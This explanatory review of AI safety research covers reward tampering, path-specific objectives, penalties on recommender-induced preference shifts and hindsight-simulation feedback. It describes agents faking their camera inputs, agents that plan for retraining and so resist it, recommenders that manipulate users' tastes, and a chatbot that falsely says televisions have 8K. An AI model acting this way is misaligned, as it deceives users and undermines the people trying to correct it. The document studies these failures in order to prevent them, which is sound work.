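For a method meant to keep AI systems correctable, the most serious drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction. For example, a household robot might have a default policy of standing still and listening. Suppose it vacuums and wakes the baby, and the parents tell it never to vacuum during naps. If the robot had stood still, the baby would have slept and the parents might never have thought of this rule, so the robot could conclude that the rule isn't part of its reward function. It would do better if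 it could infer that the parents had always cared about naps, but this wouldn't help if the experience had changed their minds.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent, which also risks locking in people's early preferences.

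Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of design as a partial remedy. The agent would learn its reward function through an uninfluenceable process, but would plan as if nobody would ever replace that process. It would then have no incentive to stop people from replacing the process if the process began to ignore them. People could correct the agent, but only if they noticed that the process was failing, and the agent would have no reason to help them notice.

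### False inputs to a sound reward function

A reward function can be exactly what people want, and safe from tampering, yet still receive false information. In another version of the grid by Everitt and colleagues, the agent's camera shows only a few nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds it shows in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to the camera's image. It gets the most reward by filling its whole view with them and going to the goal area. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes the same gap in its proof, which shows that an agent will not change its utility function but does not rule out tampering with the inputs.

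An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs to see where it is going. This reason doesn't apply if the reward function has a separate camera.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first gives the reward function the agent's entire record of actions and observations, so that it can withhold reward once the agent has added a fake diamond. They show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their argument just rewards the agent for following that policy (in the grid, stepping up, stepping right and stopping), so anyone able to write it could have programmed the agent directly.

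The second remedy, which Hibbard proposed, is to base the agent's reward on its beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. An agent that has taped pictures over its lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, and it needs accurate beliefs to plan well. For this to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

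Retraining can change how an agent represents its beliefs. An agent might use (0.9, 0.1) to represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities, and after retraining use the same pair to represent 90% confidence in the second. A reward function written for the old representation would then encourage the opposite of the intended behaviour. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that plans for such retraining may resist it, while one that ignores it when planning has no incentive to interfere.

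Opryshko and colleagues encountered the problem of false inputs in one of their seven tasks. The agent's task is to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Their method prevented this hack only when they gave the agent a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered. They did not study how to learn such accurate models for more complex environments, which they leave to future work.

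## Path-specific objectives, which ignore gains made by changing people

A counterfactual reward function keeps an agent from changing its own goal, but an agent with a fixed goal can still gain by changing people. For example, a recommender scored on clicks might gain by shifting its users' tastes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a training objective that gives no credit for such gains. It scores each action as if the users' tastes had developed as they would have without the recommender's influence.

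### Delicate and stable state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of an agent's environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Designers can't write down which beliefs a recommender should encourage, and it may be wrong for them to try. In other cases they know what they want but can't enforce it, because the agent could tamper with the reward function. The law can also restrict what they reward. For example, rewarding a trading agent for moving an asset's price could amount to market manipulation.

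They propose removing any incentive to control the delicate part, instead of specifying how it should change. This is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm it by accident. They compare a part that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Similarly, making programmers type "Delete my_repo" before they delete a project prevents accidents but doesn't stop a vandal. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions.

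### Scoring an action without its effect on people

Let Z be the delicate variable, a an action the agent is considering, and π the policy it expects to follow afterwards. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest expected value of

U(a, π, Z_a)

Here U is the total reward, and Z_a is the course that Z takes if the agent chooses a. The path-specific objective changes one term:

U(a, π, Z_ā)

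The designers choose a default action ā, and Z_ā is how Z would have developed after that action. Everything else still responds to the actual action a. In the causal diagram, using Z_ā in place of Z deletes the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. No path then leads from the action through Z to the score, so the agent has no control incentive over Z.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had already suggested a version for recommenders, which rewards a system for the clicks it would get if users still had their original opinions. Holtman gives an example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). A recommender picks five links to show one after another, and the user leaves the site the first time she doesn't click. She clicks cat links half the time and panda links only 40% of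 the time at first, but after reading one panda post she clicks every later panda link.

Five cat links get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … ≈ 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda links get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. If the user's interest in pandas had stayed at its original level, the panda links would get only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.66 clicks. A path-specific recommender therefore shows cats, and the site gets about half as many clicks.

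*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it to score. Under this definition, the ordinary recommender can intend to change the user's taste for pandas, but the path-specific one can't.

### Three baselines

Designers need some way to estimate the course that the delicate variable would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three.

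| Baseline | Assumed course of the delicate variable | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Whatever would happen under a policy they trust | A simulator that can play out that policy |
| Assumed drift | A fixed rule for how it changes by itself | Knowledge of how it normally changes |
| Frozen value | No change from its starting value | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

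They consider the default policy the most principled choice and the other two rougher substitutes. Whichever baseline designers choose must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Unlike an explicit penalty on preference shifts, this objective gives the agent no reward for keeping people on the baseline. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) explain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is often preferable, because people sometimes change their preferences in response to good arguments or evidence, and an agent rewarded for preserving their preferences would have a reason to prevent that.

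### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short route, beside a river. The agent can take the long route, try the short one, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
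| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it at its current value, the agent scores the same plan as if the person were still on the path, which gives 0. The long way gives 1, so the agent takes it and gets a melted ice cream.

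If the person has already fallen in by accident, the frozen value is "in the river". The short way then scores 10, and the agent takes it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes barged by mistake. It averaged 1.43 points. They also calculated a score with an 11-point penalty for barging, to represent what the designers really wanted. The agent averaged 0.9 on this score, while the ordinary agent, which never acted at random, got −1.

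In such a simple world, designers could just add the penalty, but they can't do this for people's tastes because they don't know which changes to penalize. The example also shows a drawback of this approach, since an agent that is indifferent to the person's position has no reason to help them out of the river.

### A recommender that changes its users

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, and users of loyal types arrive more often. A small neural network predicts what she will click and puts one article at the top of the page. Her type's loyalty g and its interest w in the top article's topic then change:

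g ← g + 0.03w

w ← w + 0.003

The simulator then rescales the type's interests, so when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. The rules crudely model two effects that researchers have linked to filter bubbles and fake news: people return to sites that suit them, and seeing a story makes them more inclined to believe it.

The network learns only to predict the current click, so it isn't rewarded for making later clicks more predictable. Krueger and colleagues found that a common technique, population-based training, can bring this incentive back. It trains many copies of a network at once (20 here) and regularly replaces the worst with duplicates of the best. A copy whose users have become predictable scores well, so it gets duplicated. Over 20 trials, this made the recommenders more accurate, but their users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders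 of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training changed users' interests more only if accuracy was above 60%.

The same thing happened in a much simpler test, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step, so an agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. Agents almost never did with ordinary training, but they often did with population-based training and large populations. This matters for MONA and decoupled approval, which rely on myopic optimization, because developers who keep whichever copies score best over time may be selecting for the long-term gains that they designed the training to ignore.

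Farquhar and colleagues reused the simulator with small changes. They treated users' interests, but not users' loyalty, as delicate because they thought it fair for a site to win loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that determines which copies survive, so it measured how well each copy would have done if interests had followed the baseline. Their default policy recommended articles at random. Their assumed drift made each type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step, and their frozen baseline kept interests at their initial values.

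Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The default policy did slightly better than the other two, and none added more than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, so the site could still come to serve mainly the users who were easiest to predict.

Interests still drifted under every baseline. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations cause more drift, because they show people the same topics more often.

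### Why context swapping backfired

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy of the network to a different group of users at every step. If a copy makes its users more predictable, the benefit then goes to the next copy that serves them. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen under ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

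On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift that population-based training caused. The groups of users start out identical but diverge as different copies influence them, so the best recommendations for one group may not suit the next.

When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison, context swapping looked effective at first because moving between groups slowed learning. But seeing varied groups also kept the networks from fitting one group too closely, which made them more accurate, and eventually they caused more drift. Each copy also returns to the same group after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

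### Earlier designs as choices of baseline

Farquhar and colleagues say that several older proposals fit the path-specific formula. These proposals differ in what they treat as delicate and in how they assume it changes over time. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) adds causal indifference, a method in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction but plans as if its actions couldn't make one more or less likely.

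| Design | Delicate variable | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the feedback | The agent's own policy, with a separately drawn action |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | A default policy |
| Current-reward-function optimization | The reward function | Frozen value |
| Reward from a saved model of users' tastes | Users' tastes | Frozen value |
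| Context swapping | The users a recommender meets | A pool of other groups, which diverge |
| Causal indifference | Whether people give a shutdown instruction | A fixed probability |

The comparison may help explain why the Q-learning version of decoupled approval had trouble without a correction. The usual proofs that training converges require a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, but decoupled approval uses that policy as its baseline, so the baseline shifts during training. Krueger and colleagues found a similar problem in their prisoner's dilemma. Because an agent's current move usually matches its last one, Q-learning can credit cooperation with points that the previous move earned. From one starting point, 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating, even without population-based training.

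All these designs are safe only if the delicate variable is stable, because they leave the agent free to change it as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption. It is more plausible for a reward function stored on an isolated computer than for the tastes of someone who reads a recommender's posts every day.

### Estimating a world that never happens

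To calculate the objective, designers must know how people would respond to the agent's chosen action if they had the tastes a different action would have left them with. They can learn this from experiments for a single step, but in general not for several steps.

Suppose today's post affects whether a user visits the site tomorrow. Her visit leads directly to more clicks, which should count, but it also changes her tastes, and clicks gained that way should not count. Calculating the effect that should count therefore requires knowing whether she would visit after the chosen post and whether she would visit after the default one. No experiment can show both for the same person. Showing the two posts to different groups gives the average result of each, but not how the two results are related within one person. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showing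 that the effect cannot be measured whenever some variable influences the outcome both in a way that should count and in a way that should not, as her visit does here.

Designers can run the same user twice in a simulator, but they need further assumptions when working with real people. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to later work by Carroll and colleagues, who infer people's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over many interactions. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning to predict clicks from data in which each user saw only one post, so that earlier posts couldn't have influenced anyone. Holtman objects that this would leave much less data, and that a real site would struggle to accurately model one user's original opinions from her clicks alone.

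Even a single decision can cause trouble. Armstrong and Gorman imagine a game with two equally good weapons, a longsword and a more expensive mace. The company's matching system pairs each new player with a stronger opponent who carries the mace. The player loses, attributes the loss to the mace, and buys one. The company then tells the system to ignore any change in how players rank the two weapons.

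A player who loses to a mace comes to rank maces higher, but she also learns how to use one. The system has to predict what she would buy if she had learned about maces but still ranked them equally with swords, and it has never seen such a player. Its data fit two theories equally well. If players buy the weapon they rank highest, she would buy the sword because it is cheaper, but if they buy the weapon they have learned to use, she would buy the mace. A system that relies on the second theory will keep sending new players against maces, just as it did before its objective was changed.

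More data might include a few players who learned about maces without changing their ranking, but those players could be very unusual. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose opponents for everyone based on what the artist did.

Holtman replies that the company could treat players' knowledge as delicate too. But each additional delicate variable leaves the system with fewer ways to increase sales, and he thinks a company willing to go that far might as well choose opponents at random.

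### Influence without an incentive

Making a behaviour useless to an agent seems to make it rarer. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measured how often language-model agents engaged in instrumental behaviour, which serves as a means to some other goal. When the agents had permission, they engaged in it in about 8% of runs if it would help with their task and in below 1% if it would not. This is only indirect evidence for path-specific objectives, because the experiment changed the agents' situation and not their training.

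An agent can also influence people without any incentive to do so. Carey and colleagues agreed with this point in reply to Armstrong and Gorman, and renamed their concept an "instrumental control incentive" to make it clearer. In the panda example, suppose instead that the user clicks her first panda link 60% of the time, so that panda links get more clicks than cat links even if her interest never changes. The path-specific recommender then shows her five panda posts, and if she clicks the first, she becomes just as hooked as if the recommender had been trying to change her. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which the posts that best match someone's current outlook also happen to radicalize him.

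Armstrong thinks the danger goes beyond ordinary side effects. The delicate variable may be closely related to something that still counts towards the score, as ranking a mace highly is related to knowing how to use it. An agent can then learn to behave as if it were manipulating the delicate variable on purpose.

Designers therefore want to know in advance whether a variable is stable. A single harmful case can show that it isn't, but Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open challenge. In 2024 Carey still considered stability an open question for all of his examples, which include recommenders and self-fulfilling predictions. His thesis defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable, whether as a means to a higher score or only as a side effect. A causal diagram can sometimes rule out impact incentives as well.

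*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) also argues for a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, based on how the system's environment really works and not only on what the system could learn about during training. Under this definition, some effects that would be classed as accidental using a diagram of the training count as incentivized. Designers who want to limit such effects, and not just remove the incentive for them, have to predict how people will change and penalize the system for those changes.

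## Penalties on the preference shifts a recommender is predicted to cause

A recommender with a path-specific objective gains nothing by changing its users, but it may still change them by accident. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that covers both accidental and deliberate changes. Before deploying a new recommender, designers predict how it would shift users' preferences, and during training they penalize shifts that depart from a baseline they consider safe.

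### Inferring preferences from clicks

A site can record the slates it shows (lists of recommended items) and what each user clicks, but not what she wants. Carroll and colleagues use lists of numbers to represent her preferences at step t (u_t) and the item she clicks (x_t). Her engagement is x_t · u_t, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, which is high when the item has features she likes.

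To get from clicks to preferences, they assume a rule for how people choose. The probability that she clicks item x is proportional to

(share of x in the slate) · e^(β x·u)

If β is large, she nearly always clicks what she likes best. If β is close to zero, her preferences barely affect what she clicks.

A neural network takes a user's past slates and clicks and outputs a probability distribution over her current preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution and the next slate into a probability for each possible click. Training adjusts the network so that the click she actually made gets a high probability, which requires no preference labels.

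Designers can then simulate a recommender before anyone has used it. At each step, the recommender proposes a slate, the network and the choice rule produce a simulated click, and the simulation adds the slate and the click to the user's history. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of the user's preferences.

An existing user's preferences may already have shifted under the old recommender, and a forecast that starts from her current preferences would miss that shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer her initial preferences from her later clicks, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

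### Safe shifts and the penalty

It is hard to define which preference shifts are bad, so Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. The simplest choice, which they call very crude, is for the user's preferences to stay at their initial value, u₀.

Their other choice allows for preference changes that would happen anyway. Ideally, it would be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything on the site. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substitute the preferences she would develop if the site recommended items at random. They call these changes natural preference shifts.

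If v_t stands for her preferences under a safe shift, the distance between the real shift and the safe one is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · v_t]

Both terms use the same click, made under the recommender being tested. The first scores it by the preferences she has now, and the second by the preferences she would have had. Training maximizes engagement minus a multiple of each distance:

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t] − ν₁D₀ − ν₂D_n

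D₀ is the distance from her initial preferences, and D_n is the distance from n_t, her preferences under random recommendations. As long as ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1, collecting the terms and rescaling gives

Σ_t E[x_t · u_t + w₀ x_t · u₀ + w_n x_t · n_t]

The penalized recommender therefore tries to find items that suit three versions of the same person. In the experiments, all three count equally.

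Suppose a site offers only cooking videos and outrage videos, and a user's engagement with each depends on her history as follows.

| Preferences used to score the click | Cooking video | Outrage video |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After random recommendations | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After weeks of outrage videos | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the recommender has spent weeks showing her outrage videos and she clicks one, her engagement is 0.9. The same click is worth 0.2 by her initial preferences and 0.4 by her natural ones, for a total of 1.5. If the recommender had left her preferences alone and she had clicked a cooking video, her engagement would be only 0.8, but the click would be worth 0.8 by her initial preferences and 0.7 by her natural ones, for a total of 2.3. Penalized training therefore favours the cooking videos over the outrage videos that ordinary training would favour.

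Now suppose her preferences have already shifted and she clicks a cooking video, perhaps because the slate contains little else. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.8, which is still higher than the 1.5 for the outrage video she would enjoy more. The distance from her initial preferences is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the penalty becomes a bonus. This happens because D measures how much better her clicks suit her new preferences than they suit the safe ones, not how far her preferences have moved.

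### The experiment with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues needed to know people's true preferences to check their method, so they simulated the users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Users' preferences start near 130°. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80°, and even less randomly near 270°, which makes them easier to engage at those angles.

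The users' preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one, so a recommender can draw someone towards 270° by filling her slates with items from that direction. Once her preferences reach 270°, a click there scores 1 by her current preferences but about −0.77 by her original ones.

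The researchers generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each and used 7,500 of them to train the user model. To test the penalty separately from the user model's errors, they first trained and scored recommenders with full access to the simulated users' true preferences. The table shows cumulative scores averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

| Clicks scored by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
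|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty produced the most engagement by concentrating users in one small region of the circle. Both baselines gave negative scores to the items these users ended up clicking. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly, even though its training did not reward later clicks. Penalized long-horizon training kept people much closer to both baselines. It reduced engagement by 30%, a loss Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

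The totals of 16.05 and 6.33 are weaker evidence than they appear. Each is the sum of the three terms that penalized training maximizes, so the penalized recommender should score higher unless its training fails. The rows for the separate terms are better evidence. They also show the bonus from the cooking example, since the penalized recommender's items suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

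### Where the learned user model went wrong

On a real site, designers would have to use the learned model to both train and score the recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained two long-horizon recommenders this way, then compared the model's estimates with the true values.

| Clicks scored by | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, true | Penalized, estimated | Penalized, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
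| Current preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Total | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The model correctly ranked the penalized recommender first. But it estimated the total of the unpenalized recommender, which shifted people most, at more than twice its actual value. If the site deployed any recommender with an estimated total above 5, it would have deployed the unpenalized one.

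The estimate of current engagement was nearly exact. Most of that error comes from the score under random recommendations, which was estimated at 1.48 instead of −1.83. This score is also the hardest for a site to check, because the site can compare predicted clicks with real ones but never observes the preferences a particular user would have had with a different recommender. Carroll and colleagues warn that these estimates can be less accurate when a new recommender puts users in situations far from those in the training data.

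### Training against a flawed model

The unpenalized recommender wasn't trained to raise its scores on the two baselines, so its inflated total came from ordinary prediction error. Penalized training does optimize those scores, and could raise them by finding users or slates for which the model is wrong. That didn't happen on any large scale in this experiment, since the model slightly underestimated the penalized recommender's total.

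The model wrongly rated the penalized recommender trained in simulation above the one trained with access to the true preferences. It estimated totals of 15.15 and 14.87, but the true totals were 15.52 and 16.05. This is a small warning sign, though chance differences between training runs could explain it. But the recommenders could choose among only six kinds of slate, which left few errors to exploit. Half of the training data also came from a policy that mostly made random recommendations, which must have helped the model predict that baseline. A real recommender chooses from a huge catalogue, and its logs come mostly from earlier systems designed to get clicks.

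A user model trained on people with fairly broad interests may not predict what would make someone's interests collapse into one topic. In a similar case from robotics, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that accurately predicted recorded movements but were useless for training. In simulators built on a single network, control policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when tested in physics. The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators had never learned what leads to one.

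Recommender designers already face a simpler version of the problem, in which the system estimates feedback that a site can eventually observe, such as ratings or watch time. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *DARLR* that many systems train against a frozen model of users' reactions, which favours items whose appeal the model overestimates. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the estimated reward where the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues also keep revising the reward estimates during training, using data from similar users, and this improved results on four datasets.

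*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training a simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its true value. This is a sensible way to find simulator errors before a recommender exploits them. To apply it to preference shifts, however, designers would need an independent measure of the true value, and getting one might mean exposing real people to the recommendations the designers are worried about.

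Language models can also simulate users, but they have the same weakness. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agents' training reward rose faster and higher, but their performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people. The simulated users made tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, while the real people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. A penalty based on such simulated users could miss much of the harm.

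### What a click reveals

Someone who clicks seven political videos out of ten may love politics, may have been shown slates containing little else, or may click without much thought. The assumed choice rule lets the network distinguish between these explanations. Carroll and colleagues consider some such assumption almost unavoidable, and point out that earlier simulations assumed much more, namely the entire process by which preferences change.

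In tests, the network's estimates remained close to the best possible ones when the choice rule was somewhat wrong, but larger errors in the rule made them worse. Wrong rules also predicted clicks less accurately, so a site could use its click data to look for a better rule. But click data wouldn't help it choose between two rules that predict the same clicks and imply different preferences.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows how persuasion can go undetected in such data. The researchers had 2,012 people make a real choice of e-book from a catalogue, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to promote them. People in both groups were about equally likely to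 keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

Because participants were assigned at random, the search group indicates what similar people choose without the sales talk. A model that inferred preferences from the chatbot users' choices alone would wrongly count the effect of the sales talk as a liking for the sponsored books. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded people who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. The experiment covered a single purchase and didn't test whether anyone's taste in books changed for longer.

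Clicks may also reveal only one kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish immediate wants from goals, identity and values, all of which can conflict with one another. Someone may click gossip every evening and still wish she read more novels. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call "preferences" explain behaviour in the moment but don't capture long-term preferences well.

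### Random recommendations as a baseline

In the experiment, random recommendations moved users from around 130° towards 80°, simply because simulated users near 80° are easier to satisfy than their neighbours. On a real site, a random feed would mostly show whatever people upload most, which could be spam or propaganda. A random feed removes the recommender's choices but doesn't give users the full view of the content that the ideal baseline requires.

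The date from which a shift is measured also matters. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch.

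If X introduced a penalty now and treated everyone's current opinions as their initial ones, the penalty would protect any changes X's algorithm had already caused. The networks that infer earlier preferences are meant to prevent this, but they can only work from existing records. For someone who has used the algorithmic feed since joining, those records include no period without it.

### Changes that people welcome

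The example with two kinds of video could instead use films in Spanish in place of the outrage videos and dubbed films in place of the cooking videos. The user has spent weeks learning Spanish from the site and now prefers the Spanish films. The numbers are the same, so the penalized recommender tries to steer her back to dubbed films. It would have scored even better by never showing her a Spanish film, which gives it a control incentive to keep her preferences as they were. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that keeps preferences fixed, and hope that combining several measures will reduce this effect.

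A real user who keeps getting recommendations that match their old tastes might leave the site. The experiment doesn't capture this risk because its simulated users have to click something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding an option to click nothing.

People's preferences also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a recommender. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, participants rated six preferences it might affect, and two weeks later they rated them again. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be noise in how people rate themselves, but penalizing every departure from initial preferences would also penalize the real changes.

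The random baseline should handle such changes better, since people have new experiences whatever a site recommends. But the simulation starts from only an estimate of someone's initial preferences, so it leaves out later events such as having a baby or changing jobs. If those events change what she clicks on, the comparison may attribute the change to the recommender.

Kanwal and Tran add that societies shape some preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and anti-smoking campaigns. They want designers to govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, partly by asking whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. That question would distinguish learning Spanish from getting hooked on outrage. But the proposal is conceptual, and a penalty based on it would need some way to measure endorsement.

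### Measuring shifts in real people

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which real people used a recommender or chatbot trained with such a penalty. Little or no published research even tracks how people's experience of a recommender changes over time, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

Historical data can be hard to interpret. Goodreads, a site for book reviews, had no algorithmic recommendations for its first four or five years. *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025) compared the periods before and after they were introduced and found that the range of genres people read had gradually narrowed since 2012, but it couldn't attribute this to the recommender. Recommendations are also less prominent on Goodreads than on many other sites.

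Randomized experiments with chatbots have found clearer effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot told to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. Their judgements moved only on the scenarios they discussed with the persuasive chatbot, and the effect was larger two weeks later than right after. If that holds in larger studies, a penalty based on a short simulation could miss much of a shift that is still growing.

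In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues.

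| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The impersonal group is a measured baseline, so it requires no choice rule or simulated person. It shows how a month of using the same chatbot affects people when the conversations stay off personal matters. Comparing the groups gives only average effects, and only after people have been exposed, so it can't replace a forecast made before deployment. But designers could use it to check a forecast if they recorded the user model's prediction for each group in advance.

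The answers are also self-reports, and Shi and colleagues didn't track whom people turned to. People were more likely to choose AI afterwards if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. They may have found it more helpful than expected, or the validation may have drawn them away from friends who would sometimes disagree. A penalty on the size of the shift would treat both cases the same.

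## Hindsight simulation, which rates advice after showing a simulated outcome

A penalty on preference shifts compares people with a baseline, but it can't show whether a chatbot's advice helped them. One way to find out is to ask them once they know how things turned out, but developers usually ask at the end of the conversation. A customer who has just heard that a cheap television has everything she wants can only predict whether she will be happy with it, and most of what she knows about it came from the chatbot she is rating.

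Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gives chatbots an incentive to raise people's expectations. The false hope may be harmless, but it can lead people into bad decisions. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. This hindsight feedback doesn't depend on the evaluators' own predictions. Liang (2024) first presented the method at a workshop. The published version, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), came out in July and covers advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses.

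### From advice to rating

In one test case, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, and all of them have only 4K. The chatbot knows this, but the customer sees only the prices. Training on such a case has five steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and gets its advice.
2. She decides which television to buy, or leaves without one.
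3. A world model that has not seen the conversation simulates what happens next. If she bought a television, she might find that it has only 4K.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the simulated outcome rates the chatbot, or says which of two chatbots served her better.
5. Developers train the chatbot on this feedback.

After ordinary training, which skips the third step, the chatbot told the customer that two of the televisions had 8K, and she bought the cheaper one. After hindsight training, it told her that none of them had 8K, and she bought nothing.

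Because the method changes only the feedback, it works with existing training algorithms. Liang and colleagues used two common ones, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO trains the chatbot on new replies scored by a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. DPO skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

Developers could instead wait for real outcomes, but this would be slow, and people would suffer the results of bad advice before the chatbot could learn from them. Liang and colleagues use simulated outcomes to avoid both problems.

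### Foresight value and hindsight value

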